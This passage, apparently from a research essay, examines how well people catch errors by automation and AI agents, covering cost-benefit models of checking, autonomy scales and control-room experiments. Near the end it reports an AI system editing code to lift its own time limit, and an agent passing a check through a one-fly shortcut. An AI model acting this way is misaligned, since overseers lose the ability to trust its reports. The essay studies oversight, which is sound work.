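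An experiment could separate the effects of automation stage and ease of checking by crossing the two. It could include an email, which is easy to check, and an image reconstruction, which is hard to check, but two other cases would be more informative: a literature summary, which is early-stage but hard to check, and a late-stage agent whose choices are easy to check, such as one that renames files to a pattern the user has specified. If people catch most of the renaming errors and miss most of those in the summary, the stage of automation does little to predict how well they monitor.

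The stage of automation also affects how long checking takes. When a tool chooses ten actions in a row, its user sees less of what happened and needs longer to reconstruct it. Part of any effect of stage may therefore come from the added checking time. Suppose a designer makes an agent display each choice with the evidence behind it, so that verifying a choice takes no longer than verifying a line in a summary. If checking time is the whole explanation, users should then catch the agent's errors as often as errors in the summary. If the loss of active choosing matters in itself, they should still miss more of the agent's errors.

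Expertise can change how much effort it takes to check the same automation. The data scientist who wrote down his experience for the image-reconstruction model could presumably recognise a bad parameter quickly, while a newcomer might need a week to learn how. That difference in effort is a reason to expect different catch rates, but the automation's stage and level don't predict this because they are the same for both people.

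The rival explanation can fit any result after the fact, because if people miss errors, one can always say that checking must have been harder than it looked. To make it a testable prediction, researchers have to measure the effort of checking beforehand, for example as the time a competent person takes to verify an output to a stated standard. If people then skim a three-line email and miss a wrong date, that would be evidence against the explanation.

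### How much monitoring is enough

The cost of checking also gives a precise meaning to "enough" monitoring. Let *p* be the probability that an output contains an error, and *d* the probability that a check finds the error if there is one. Let *C* be the cost of letting the error through, over and above the cost of fixing it now, and *k* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pC*. With one, it is *k* + *p*(1 − *d*)*C*, because the person pays for the check and still misses some errors. The check is worth making when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

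*p* · *d* · *C* > *k*.

Suppose an email copilot makes a mistake in 5% of drafts, a read-through finds 95% of the mistakes, and each missed mistake takes ten minutes to apologize for and correct. Reading a draft then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10 minutes, or about 28 seconds. That is longer than it takes to read a short email, but probably not a long one.

The safety specialist at Argonne wanted a tool that could query his team's database of chemical elements after a laboratory fire and report the total amount of activity that had been in the room. At the time, this meant exporting the data and doing the sum in a spreadsheet. Suppose that the tool is wrong once in 500 queries, that the manual sum catches 90% of the mistakes, and that a mistake leads to 200 hours of misdirected work. Checking the tool's answer with the manual sum is then worthwhile if it takes less than almost 22 minutes,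 though time is also more valuable during a fire. The tool is wrong far less often than the email copilot but warrants a much longer check, even though it only retrieves and adds up information.

The inequality fits an argument by the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki that infrequent checking is complacent only if it falls below the optimal rate. A person who checks at that rate will still miss some errors, so a missed error doesn't prove complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in safety investigations, quotes their objection from 2000 that the charge of complacency serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the system's design. A designer who makes checking slower raises *k*, and a user who then checks less may be responding sensibly.

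Applying this standard to real people can change whether their poor monitoring is attributed to complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often someone should look at an automated task in a flight simulation while doing other tasks, and penalized departures from that pattern. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but became more efficient over time. The researchers took this as evidence that complacency did not cause the poor monitoring. In their model, the best pattern of looking was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the inequality above, halving *p* halves the value of a check. The "optimal rate" therefore depends on how a researcher values attention.

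Someone who checks too little may not see the risk, or may see it and choose to tolerate it. Aerossurance describes a 2012 conference paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones proposed asking which of these is true instead of using the label "complacency". A scientist who thinks an agent errs once in a thousand runs, when the true figure is one in ten, has the wrong *p* and needs information. A scientist who knows the figure and doesn't mind has put a low value on *C*. The user does the checking, but much of the harm from a wrong plot falls on colleagues and readers, so a level of checking that suits the user can be too low for the laboratory.

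### Twenty steps

With an agent, the user also has to decide where to check. Suppose an agent works through 20 steps, with an independent 1% chance of an error at each. About 18% of runs will contain at least one error. If the user inspects every step and finds and corrects 80% of the errors, about 4% of runs will still contain at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 0.04.

Now suppose the user checks only the final result, and half of the errors leave a visible trace in it. If the user again finds 80% of the visible errors, they catch 40% of all errors, and the chance of at least one uncaught error rises to 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.6)²⁰, or about 11%.

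The result changes with a better agent. In the last row of the table, the check is still the weaker one, but the chance of an error drops to 0.1% per step.

| Error chance per step | What the user checks | Catch rate | Chance that an error survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Every step | 80% | 3.9% |
| 1% | Final result only | 40% | 11.3% |
| 0.1% | Final result only | 40% | 1.2% |

Someone who moves from the first row to the last catches half as large a share of the errors but misses fewer errors in total. The framework would be right about catch rates, yet the laboratory's results would be more accurate. The error rate doesn't have to fall tenfold for this to happen. Any rate below about 0.33% per step is enough, because at that rate checking only the final result leaves as many errors as checking every step did at 1%.

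The user's change of habit may also be sensible. If an uncaught error wastes eight hours of work, it is worth spending up to nearly four minutes inspecting a single step when the error rate is 1%, but only 23 seconds when it is 0.1%, which is too short for most people to verify a step of data analysis.

The gain disappears if people respond to a better agent by giving it longer jobs. If a job has 200 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of error, and the user checks only the final result, the chance of an uncaught error is back at 11%. Real errors also aren't independent, because a wrong assumption at step 3 can spoil everything after it, which would concentrate errors in fewer runs. The example holds the user's skill at detecting errors constant, although a person who rarely sees errors may get worse at spotting them.

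A more troublesome assumption is that the user knows *p*. Over ten runs, the agent with a 1% error rate will make two errors on average, but a user who looks only at final results has a 45% chance of noticing none. After ten clean plots in a row, that user may naturally think the agent is nearly perfect. Because they see only the errors that show in the final results, they will base their amount of checking on an error rate that is too low. Occasionally inspecting the intermediate steps therefore improves the estimate of *p* for every later decision, a benefit the inequality leaves out.

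### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Researchers have built new scales for AI agents, some of which suit laboratory tools better than a scale from undersea robotics. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, and distinguish five roles for the user.

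An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. Feng and colleagues place products called copilots at this level. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and directions while the agent leads, but may be unable to edit the output directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

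Feng and colleagues illustrate the five roles with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an approver, the agent asks for login details and confirms that the report should be an informal document with bullet points. It skips articles it can't open and decides for itself which datasets to download and analyse. On the older scale, this agent is at level 5 for the format and level 7 or above for the data. The user therefore approves the format, which anyone could check at a glance, but not the choice of data, which is most likely to produce a wrong conclusion.

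The roles describe what a person can do about an error. A collaborator who spots an invented reference can take the task back, while an observer can only shut everything down. The role therefore limits how useful it is to catch an error, but doesn't predict how often a person will catch one. Feng and colleagues list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for agents with approvers. They also suggest that a user's intervention could make the result worse if the material is too complex for the user to follow. Any estimate of the value of checking should include that possibility, because a check that sometimes rejects correct work does harm as well as taking time. As errors become rarer, a larger share of the rejections will be mistaken.

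The proposed test of autonomy measures how much help an agent needs, so it doesn't show how well people monitor the agent. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it increasing help until it passes, and the amount of help needed determines its level. An agent that passes alone with a 90% success rate would count as fully autonomous, but the test would not measure whether anyone would have noticed the failures in the other 10% of tasks.

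Users may also misunderstand the role the developer intended for them. Someone meant to be an approver may act only as an observer. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, cites work by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure of their own part in the interaction and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

Organisations are nevertheless starting to use the roles to decide how much control an agent needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) links the operator and collaborator roles to low risk, the consultant and approver roles to medium risk and the observer role to high risk. Assessors also score the agent on twelve dimensions, such as how far damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and a single high score puts the agent in the top tier. Most of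 these dimensions concern the harm an error could do, and none covers the chance that the user would notice the error. On the autonomy dimension, an agent that needs a person in the loop for every action gets the lowest risk score, even if that person approves each request without reading it.

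## Experiments with operators of conventional automation

The autonomy scales leave out the chance that a user will notice an error, but experimenters can measure it directly by planting a known number of errors in a machine's work. Researchers were running such experiments with conventional automation by the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. However, much of the evidence cited for the levels-of-automation framework instead concerns how well operators cope once the machine has stopped working.

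### Faults that the automation missed

One founding experiment came from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory, several years before he helped devise the framework. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults ran a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted off centre. The software usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

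For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

People with the changeable software soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. Those with the constant software caught significantly fewer in every block after the first. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the other group.

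Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 participants in all. They found the same gap after about 20 minutes. When people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, detection was very efficient, whether or not the software's reliability varied. This matters for workflow agents because people often start an agent so that they can do something else while it runs.

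In the constant group, participants whose software missed seven faults per block caught about the same share of the missed faults as participants whose software missed two. If the catch rates were equal, three and a half times as many faults went uncaught with the worse software. People who matched their checking to the error rate would have watched the worse software more closely. The subgroups were small, though, and could have hidden a moderate difference.

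These experiments show that people miss errors made by automation they are used to. The experiments don't test the framework's levels, because the software did the same job for every participant and only its reliability differed.

Another experiment in the 1992 report separately measured how well people notice automation's lapses and how well they perform a task after taking it back, two abilities that later work often treats together. Participants did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one of them to the software for ten minutes, and then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times. The software occasionally let the target drift or reacted late. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these lapses in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Yet they performed no worse than before when they took the task back. Ten minutes may be too short for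 skills to fade, and the participants reported the lapses from memory.

### Level of control and slow recovery

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment that varied how much control people kept when automation helped them make navigation decisions. The automation was an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend a choice. When it failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had stopped working through the problem and were only taking in the system's answers.

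The slowdown was greatest with a system that acted once the participant agreed, according to a summary in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). That arrangement resembles an agent's approval prompts. But the slowdown was in how quickly people decided for themselves once the system was no longer available, so it does not show how many bad recommendations they would have accepted while it was running.

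### Pooling 18 experiments

By 2014 there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. It turned the lumberjack effect from conventional wisdom into a statistical claim. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), a later paper by several of the meta-analysis researchers, describes the criteria for including a study. Each of the eighteen included studies had to compare different degrees of automation, measure performance on the automated task, and measure either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure.

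Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each study, it ranked manual work 0 and gave the automated conditions higher ranks as the degree of automation rose. It also ranked the conditions by outcome, placing one above another if it did significantly better and treating them as tied if the difference was not significant.

Kendall's tau then measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions in a study. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher outcome, and *D* the number in which it has the lower one. Let *N* be the number of pairs and *T* the number that tie on the outcome. If no conditions tie on automation,

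*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*)).

A value of +1 means that the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means that there was no consistent trend. The meta-analysis averaged the studies' values, giving each study the same weight.

| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average τ | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
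| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 | about 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit for routine work is the best-supported result. The declines in return-to-manual performance and situation awareness are less certain. The tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction, and two-tailed tests would double the *p* values for these declines to about 0.06 and 0.10. For workload, *p* is 0.056 in the published table, but the *t* value beside it (−1.28, from 12 studies) corresponds to about 0.11.

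Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. A loss of two seconds and a loss of two minutes both count as a lower rank if they are statistically significant. A laboratory therefore cannot use the average of −0.34 to estimate how much worse its staff would perform. The average shows only that return-to-manual performance tended to fall as automation increased, as predicted. Performance fell in five of the nine studies, showed essentially no trend in three and rose in one.

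The meta-analysis counted two kinds of uncaught error as signs of poor situation awareness: following wrong advice and missing a problem that the automation had not flagged. It combined these errors with scores from questionnaires and from tests of what operators knew. The −0.29 is therefore the closest the meta-analysis comes to a result about catch rates, but it also reflects those scores.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

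The most influential finding was that the drawbacks appear when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. Six of the 18 studies compared aids on either side of this line. In these six, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance reached −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the studies. The idea that choosing actions keeps people familiar with the situation draws on the generation effect, in which people remember things better when they have produced them themselves.

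That −0.90 is based on two studies, because the other four in the group had no return-to-manual data. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues had a tau of −0.82, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) had a tau of −1.00. The same three researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology wrote both.

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system ran itself until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure steady for the minute that the repair took. One group of 14 always worked by hand. Three other groups of 14 had an aid for part of the session:

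- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The advice aid named the fault and listed what to do about it.
- The acting aid did both, and carried out the steps itself once the student agreed.

All four groups worked by hand in the first 40-minute block. The aids were available in the next three blocks and removed for the fifth. The researchers compared the first and last blocks on three measures. The accuracy of the students' diagnoses did not change significantly, and they identified faults faster in the last block, probably because of practice. The only sign of a problem was in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range. Students who had used the diagnosis or advice aid improved on this measure, while those who had used the acting aid got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called these signs "weak".

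The acting aid did worse than the diagnosis and advice aids, which tied, so two of the three pairs are discordant and the study's τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −0.82. But the boundary lies between the diagnosis aid and the advice aid, where the experiment found no difference. The loss appeared one step later, when the machine carried out the actions as well as recommending them. One of the two studies behind the −0.90 therefore doesn't place the loss at the boundary.

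Its result makes more sense as the loss of a specific skill. Students who had let the acting aid stabilise the oxygen got no practice at stabilising it, and afterwards they lacked that skill. They still diagnosed faults as well as the others, although all three aids had been doing the diagnosis for two hours. Similarly, a scientist who hands over curve fitting might fit curves less well by hand a year later but still judge the results as well as before.

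Averaging taus can also hide an effect of this kind. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested a range of levels on a dynamic control task and has a return-to-manual tau of almost exactly zero. Yet Manzey and colleagues cite it for finding that people had trouble taking over from aids that carried out actions. Tau detects only a steady trend, so it can miss problems with particular kinds of automation.

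### The wrong diagnosis

In the fifth block of the space-capsule experiment, every student knew that the aid was gone. The fourth block was much more like the case of an agent producing a wrong plot, because the aid misdiagnosed a seventh fault and presented that diagnosis in the same form as all the earlier correct ones.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis and 24 (57%) caught the error. In the group that worked by hand, 13 of 14 (93%) identified the same fault correctly.

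The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students the wrong diagnosis misled: 43% with the diagnosis aid, 50% with the advice aid and 36% with the acting aid. The acting aid misled the smallest share, though it was the only one that harmed return-to-manual performance. Each group had only 14 students, so one student changes a group's result by seven percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The results still don't support the prediction that catch rates fall as automation increases.

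The simulation hid its readings until the student clicked on them, so the researchers could see which ones each student had checked. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so failing to look was not the main problem either. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students had opened the readings without taking in what they saw.

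The researchers tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the acting aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Some students had skipped part of the check. Others had opened the right readings but could not report the contradiction, and still others reported it correctly but had followed the aid anyway.

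The second experiment also varied students' experience with the aid. Some saw it succeed 5 times before the critical error and others 20 times, and half of the groups had also seen it fail at the start. A failure affected trust and checking more strongly than a run of successes did. In earlier studies from the same line of research, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to skip the checks. In the first experiment, 43% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had been explicitly warned to verify each one. An occasional planted error might therefore improve checking more than a written warning.

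Students also checked slightly less when a diagnosis was harder to verify, which fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort. While the aids were giving correct diagnoses, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for moderately complex faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which could be verified only by adjusting the system and watching its response. The three groups checked simple faults equally thoroughly, but on the most complex faults, students with the acting aid skipped more steps than the others. They usually read the gauges and left out the adjustments. If this pattern holds more widely, the degree of automation matters most when an output is hard to verify, as much of what agents produce is.

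Other experiments with wrong advice disagree about the effect of the degree of automation. In a 2007 study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, people made simulated command-and-control decisions with an aid that either organised information or helped with the decision at one of three levels. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than having no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific option, as the framework predicts. Lorenz and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in 2002, using an earlier version of the space-capsule simulation. Their most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it in time. People who used it spent longer cross-checking its diagnoses and did better once it had broken down completely. However, they had nothing else to do about the fault during the fixed veto period, so the extra time may have led to the extra checking. An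 agent that pauses for a minute before each important action might have the same benefit for a reason unrelated to its level of automation.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, object that most of this evidence comes from students. Their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, points out that only 4 of the 18 pooled studies tested anyone else. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Another gave serving personnel a task from an imagined future that only partly matched their experience. Only the other two, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots, tested professionals on recognisable versions of their own jobs.

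Taken alone, these four studies show no pattern. Their taus for routine performance are −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average about 0.05. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and its tau was 0. Four studies are far too few to establish that the effect is absent, but the meta-analysis therefore offers almost no evidence about experts, and Jamieson and Skraaning complain that it includes no warning about this.

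*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures using a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, from manual upward. More automation did not significantly affect their workload or their handling of failures. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall.

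*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning) explains that the experiment dates from 2002 and was one of four that the two researchers had re-analysed. An earlier experiment on automated procedures, in a French simulator, found that automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance when the automation failed, awareness or workload. Its participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistics suggest that only about six people took part, so the null results are weak evidence.

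In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, and identified 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm to performance had not occurred.

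The remaining study is the most relevant to classifying language-model tools. In 1998 a team of specialists had designed six scenarios and rated each as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the ratings from records of the plant's automatic devices: how many were active, for how long, and how often people had taken over from them. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula. A nuclear plant has many separate controllers, interlocks and automatic sequences, and combining them into one level of automation requires arbitrary choices. An agent with several sub-agents and a dozen tools is hard to classify for the same reason.

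Some practitioners have dropped levels for this reason. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report on flight automation in which several airlines had begun with strict definitions of levels. The airlines learned from experience that pilots switch features on and off in combinations that don't fit a simple ranking, and they rewrote their policies. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room was finding the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These complaints are about describing and designing automation, so levels could still predict errors. But using them to do so requires knowing a system's level, and these practitioners could not agree on one.

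### Whether the nuclear study tested the right failure

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the aid itself did not fail. In the scenario that Jamieson and Skraaning analysed, a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system did not close, while the procedure system kept working correctly. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid, such as suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical condition. An aid that works should help people deal with a broken valve, and a more capable one might help more.

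This objection is persuasive, and it matters for laboratories. If a pump on an instrument fails and an agent reports the failure correctly, the scientist who fixes the pump has not caught an error by the agent. If the agent instead reports that the pump is fine, the scientist has to disbelieve the agent to make the same repair. A study that counts both cases as "failures" would overstate how well people catch an agent's mistakes.

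There seems to be the same ambiguity in Jamieson and Skraaning's own records. Their 2018 table lists what appears to be the same experiment, with a result of zero for routine performance and no result for performance after a failure. But the published article, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, states that the study did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, the study could not test the half of the lumberjack effect that concerns routine performance.

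Wickens and colleagues also dispute the rise in situation awareness. The questionnaire asked operators which plant readings were important at a given moment. An operator could answer correctly from general knowledge of the plant without knowing whether a particular valve was open. The theory requires awareness that includes current values. The finding may therefore show only that automated procedures helped crews keep track of which readings mattered, which would still be useful.

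With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a loss in failure performance. One result did fit the lumberjack effect, since operators reported more difficulty with feeling out of the loop when there was more automation (*F*(3,63) = 5.12). Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because measured performance did not change. Wickens and colleagues think it deserved more because these ratings addressed the issue most directly. Both positions are reasonable. People can feel less in control without performing worse, but a performance measure from eight crews per condition is a weak reason to dismiss the operators' ratings.

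The exchange neither proves nor refutes the effect for experts. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to complex real-world work "an open issue". This considerably limits the framework's usefulness for forecasting, because laboratories most want to forecast the errors of experts doing complex work.

### Signallers, controllers and pilots

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six railway signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers worked in a training simulator of their own area for half an hour at each of three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every train's route by hand. At the middle level, they used fixed routes that the system repeated. At the highest level, they used software that set routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through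 each session, a platform at a busy station closed.

The signallers' punctuality scores averaged 75% when they worked by hand, 82% with fixed routes and 85% with the automatic software, although the last two did not differ significantly. Their workload on a nine-point scale was 5.0, 3.8 and 2.7 respectively. They also spent more time sitting back and looking at the screens, an average of 365 seconds with the automatic software compared with 22 seconds by hand, with large differences between individuals.

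The signallers sat back but still intervened when the platform closed. They knew the automatic software could not be trusted to cope with every closure, so they placed electronic reminders on the surrounding signals, which prevented it from sending trains there. Their reported workload with the software roughly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.7, but remained lower than at the other levels of automation.

This is how expert supervision ought to work, but the circumstances were favourable. A researcher announced the closure, so nobody had to discover it, and the signallers knew from years of experience where the software went wrong. Balfe and colleagues planted no error in the software's routing and did not measure situation awareness. Their performance score covered the whole half hour, so it does not show how performance differed between the normal period and the disruption. The study supports the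 part of the lumberjack effect that concerns routine performance, but it did not measure how often signallers catch the software's errors. In a laboratory, the nearest equivalent is a scientist who knows that an agent mishandles a certain detector and blocks it from using that detector's files. This safeguard depends on the scientist already knowing about the weakness.

Experts do less well when the automation makes mistakes without warning. Balfe and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which experienced air traffic controllers used software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software improved their performance only when it identified every conflict correctly.

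The experiment that best matches the framework's prediction is Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of how airline pilots responded to ice building up in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for different responses. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. According to Manzey and colleagues, both aids led to more correct responses than no aid when they were right, and fewer when they were wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. This happened even though the pilots could feel aircraft motion that contradicted the aid.

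The participants in this study were professionals, and it compared automation that analyses with automation that chooses. The automation failed by giving a plausible wrong answer. The study therefore supports the framework on catching errors more strongly than the −0.90 figure does. However, it is a single experiment about decisions that pilots have to make quickly, whereas a scientist can usually leave a plot until the next day and may or may not use that time to check it.

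The best-supported expectation is therefore that expert laboratory staff using an aid will accept some errors they would not have made alone. Pilots did so despite their training, and students did so with the contradicting readings open in front of them. It is less certain that staff will accept more errors from an aid that also chooses the action, because the pilots and Rovira's participants did but Manzey's students did not. The evidence for this second prediction is strong enough to justify an experiment, but too weak for a laboratory to assume that an agent's errors will be missed more often than a copilot's solely because of the agent's level of automation.

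The return-to-manual results are relevant to a different risk, that staff will be unable to do an analysis themselves if the agent becomes unavailable. A laboratory could test for that by switching the agent off for a week. To test whether staff catch the agent's mistakes, the laboratory would have to leave it running and deliberately insert errors into its work.

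## What the framework assumes about a human monitor, and what language models change

Each fault in the simulated space capsule had one correct diagnosis, and the students could look up readings that refuted a wrong one. The aid did the same job throughout, and the students supervised it while it worked. Research on supervisory control usually assumes these conditions because control rooms and cockpits provide most of them, but a scientist who gives an agent a folder of data may have none of them.

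Some of these conditions were doubtful long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants were asking operators to do monitoring that nobody could manage.

### A visible state

A gauge in the capsule showed what a sensor had measured, whatever the diagnosis aid reported, so a student could use the gauge to check the aid. An agent instead leaves a trace, a text record of its messages, commands and reasoning.

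Traces can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log to check the answer would take about half an hour, and looking up the birthplaces might well be quicker.

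Reading the whole trace doesn't help if the text is wrong about why the agent acted. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one of the 17 software developers interviewed estimated that the agent was wrong 10% of the time about why it had done something. This is only one person's impression. But such an explanation is a worse check than a gauge, because the model that may have made the error also wrote the explanation.

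In defence of the assumption, much of a trace records which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, rather than its explanations. A scientist can rerun those commands on the same data, which an operator can't do with a nuclear plant. Visible readings didn't guarantee that a monitor would catch an error either, since the capsule students opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

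### A known right answer

A monitor has to know how the process should behave. Bainbridge pointed out that this can take special training or displays, for example when conditions in a chemical batch have to follow a set course over time. She saw a worse problem where a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough. If the operator and the computer then disagree, it is unclear which to believe, which leaves the operator with "an impossible task".

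Theoretical physicists have run into this problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution matched the agent's answer.

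Suppose an agent gets 2% of such problems wrong and a scientist gets 6% wrong, independently. When only one of them is wrong, it is the scientist about three-quarters of the time. If she always trusted her own answer over the agent's, the error rate would rise from 2% to 6%, and she would think she had caught an error each time she overruled a correct answer.

Comparing answers is still useful if a disagreement prompts a recheck. In this example, both answers are wrong only 0.12% of the time, so resolving every disagreement correctly would remove nearly all of the agent's errors. Chandra and colleagues did much the same when they went back to the experts. But someone has to solve each problem independently, which takes up the day the agent saved.

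Checking one agent's work against a second agent's would be cheaper. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt more confident when two agents given the same prompt agreed. However, different agents can make the same mistake. On one of the physics problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from different companies, both took formulas for five dimensions from a published paper when the problem had four.

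A monitor who knows the right answer may still miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that was testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. An agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems in theoretical physics, makes the similar point that numerical agreement alone does not establish that a derivation is valid.

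Often, though, a monitor knows some property of the right answer without knowing the answer. In another of the team's tasks, agents had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

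### Distinct failures

In Parasuraman's flight simulation, each fault began at a known moment. Faults in real plants don't always have such a clear start. Bainbridge observed that outright breakdowns are fairly easy to identify, but that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

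Language models often make errors that are hard to notice. An invented citation has authors, a title and a year, just like a real one. Ryo described how every label can shift by one video frame when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. The code runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks plausible. In one of the physics problems, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used starting values from a relevant paper although the problem specified different ones.

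An agent may also work around an obstacle that would have alerted the user. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit. According to Passi and Singh, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only a completed run would not have known about the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study with 36 participants, people were often highly confident even when they missed silent defects in an agent's work.

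In the older research, only the return-to-manual results require a failure that everyone can see. The capsule aid and the pilots' icing aid both gave plausible output when they were wrong. Programmers can also make some silent failures visible. For example, they can have an analysis stop if it uses fewer files than the folder contains, provided the agent can't edit the check.

### A fixed function

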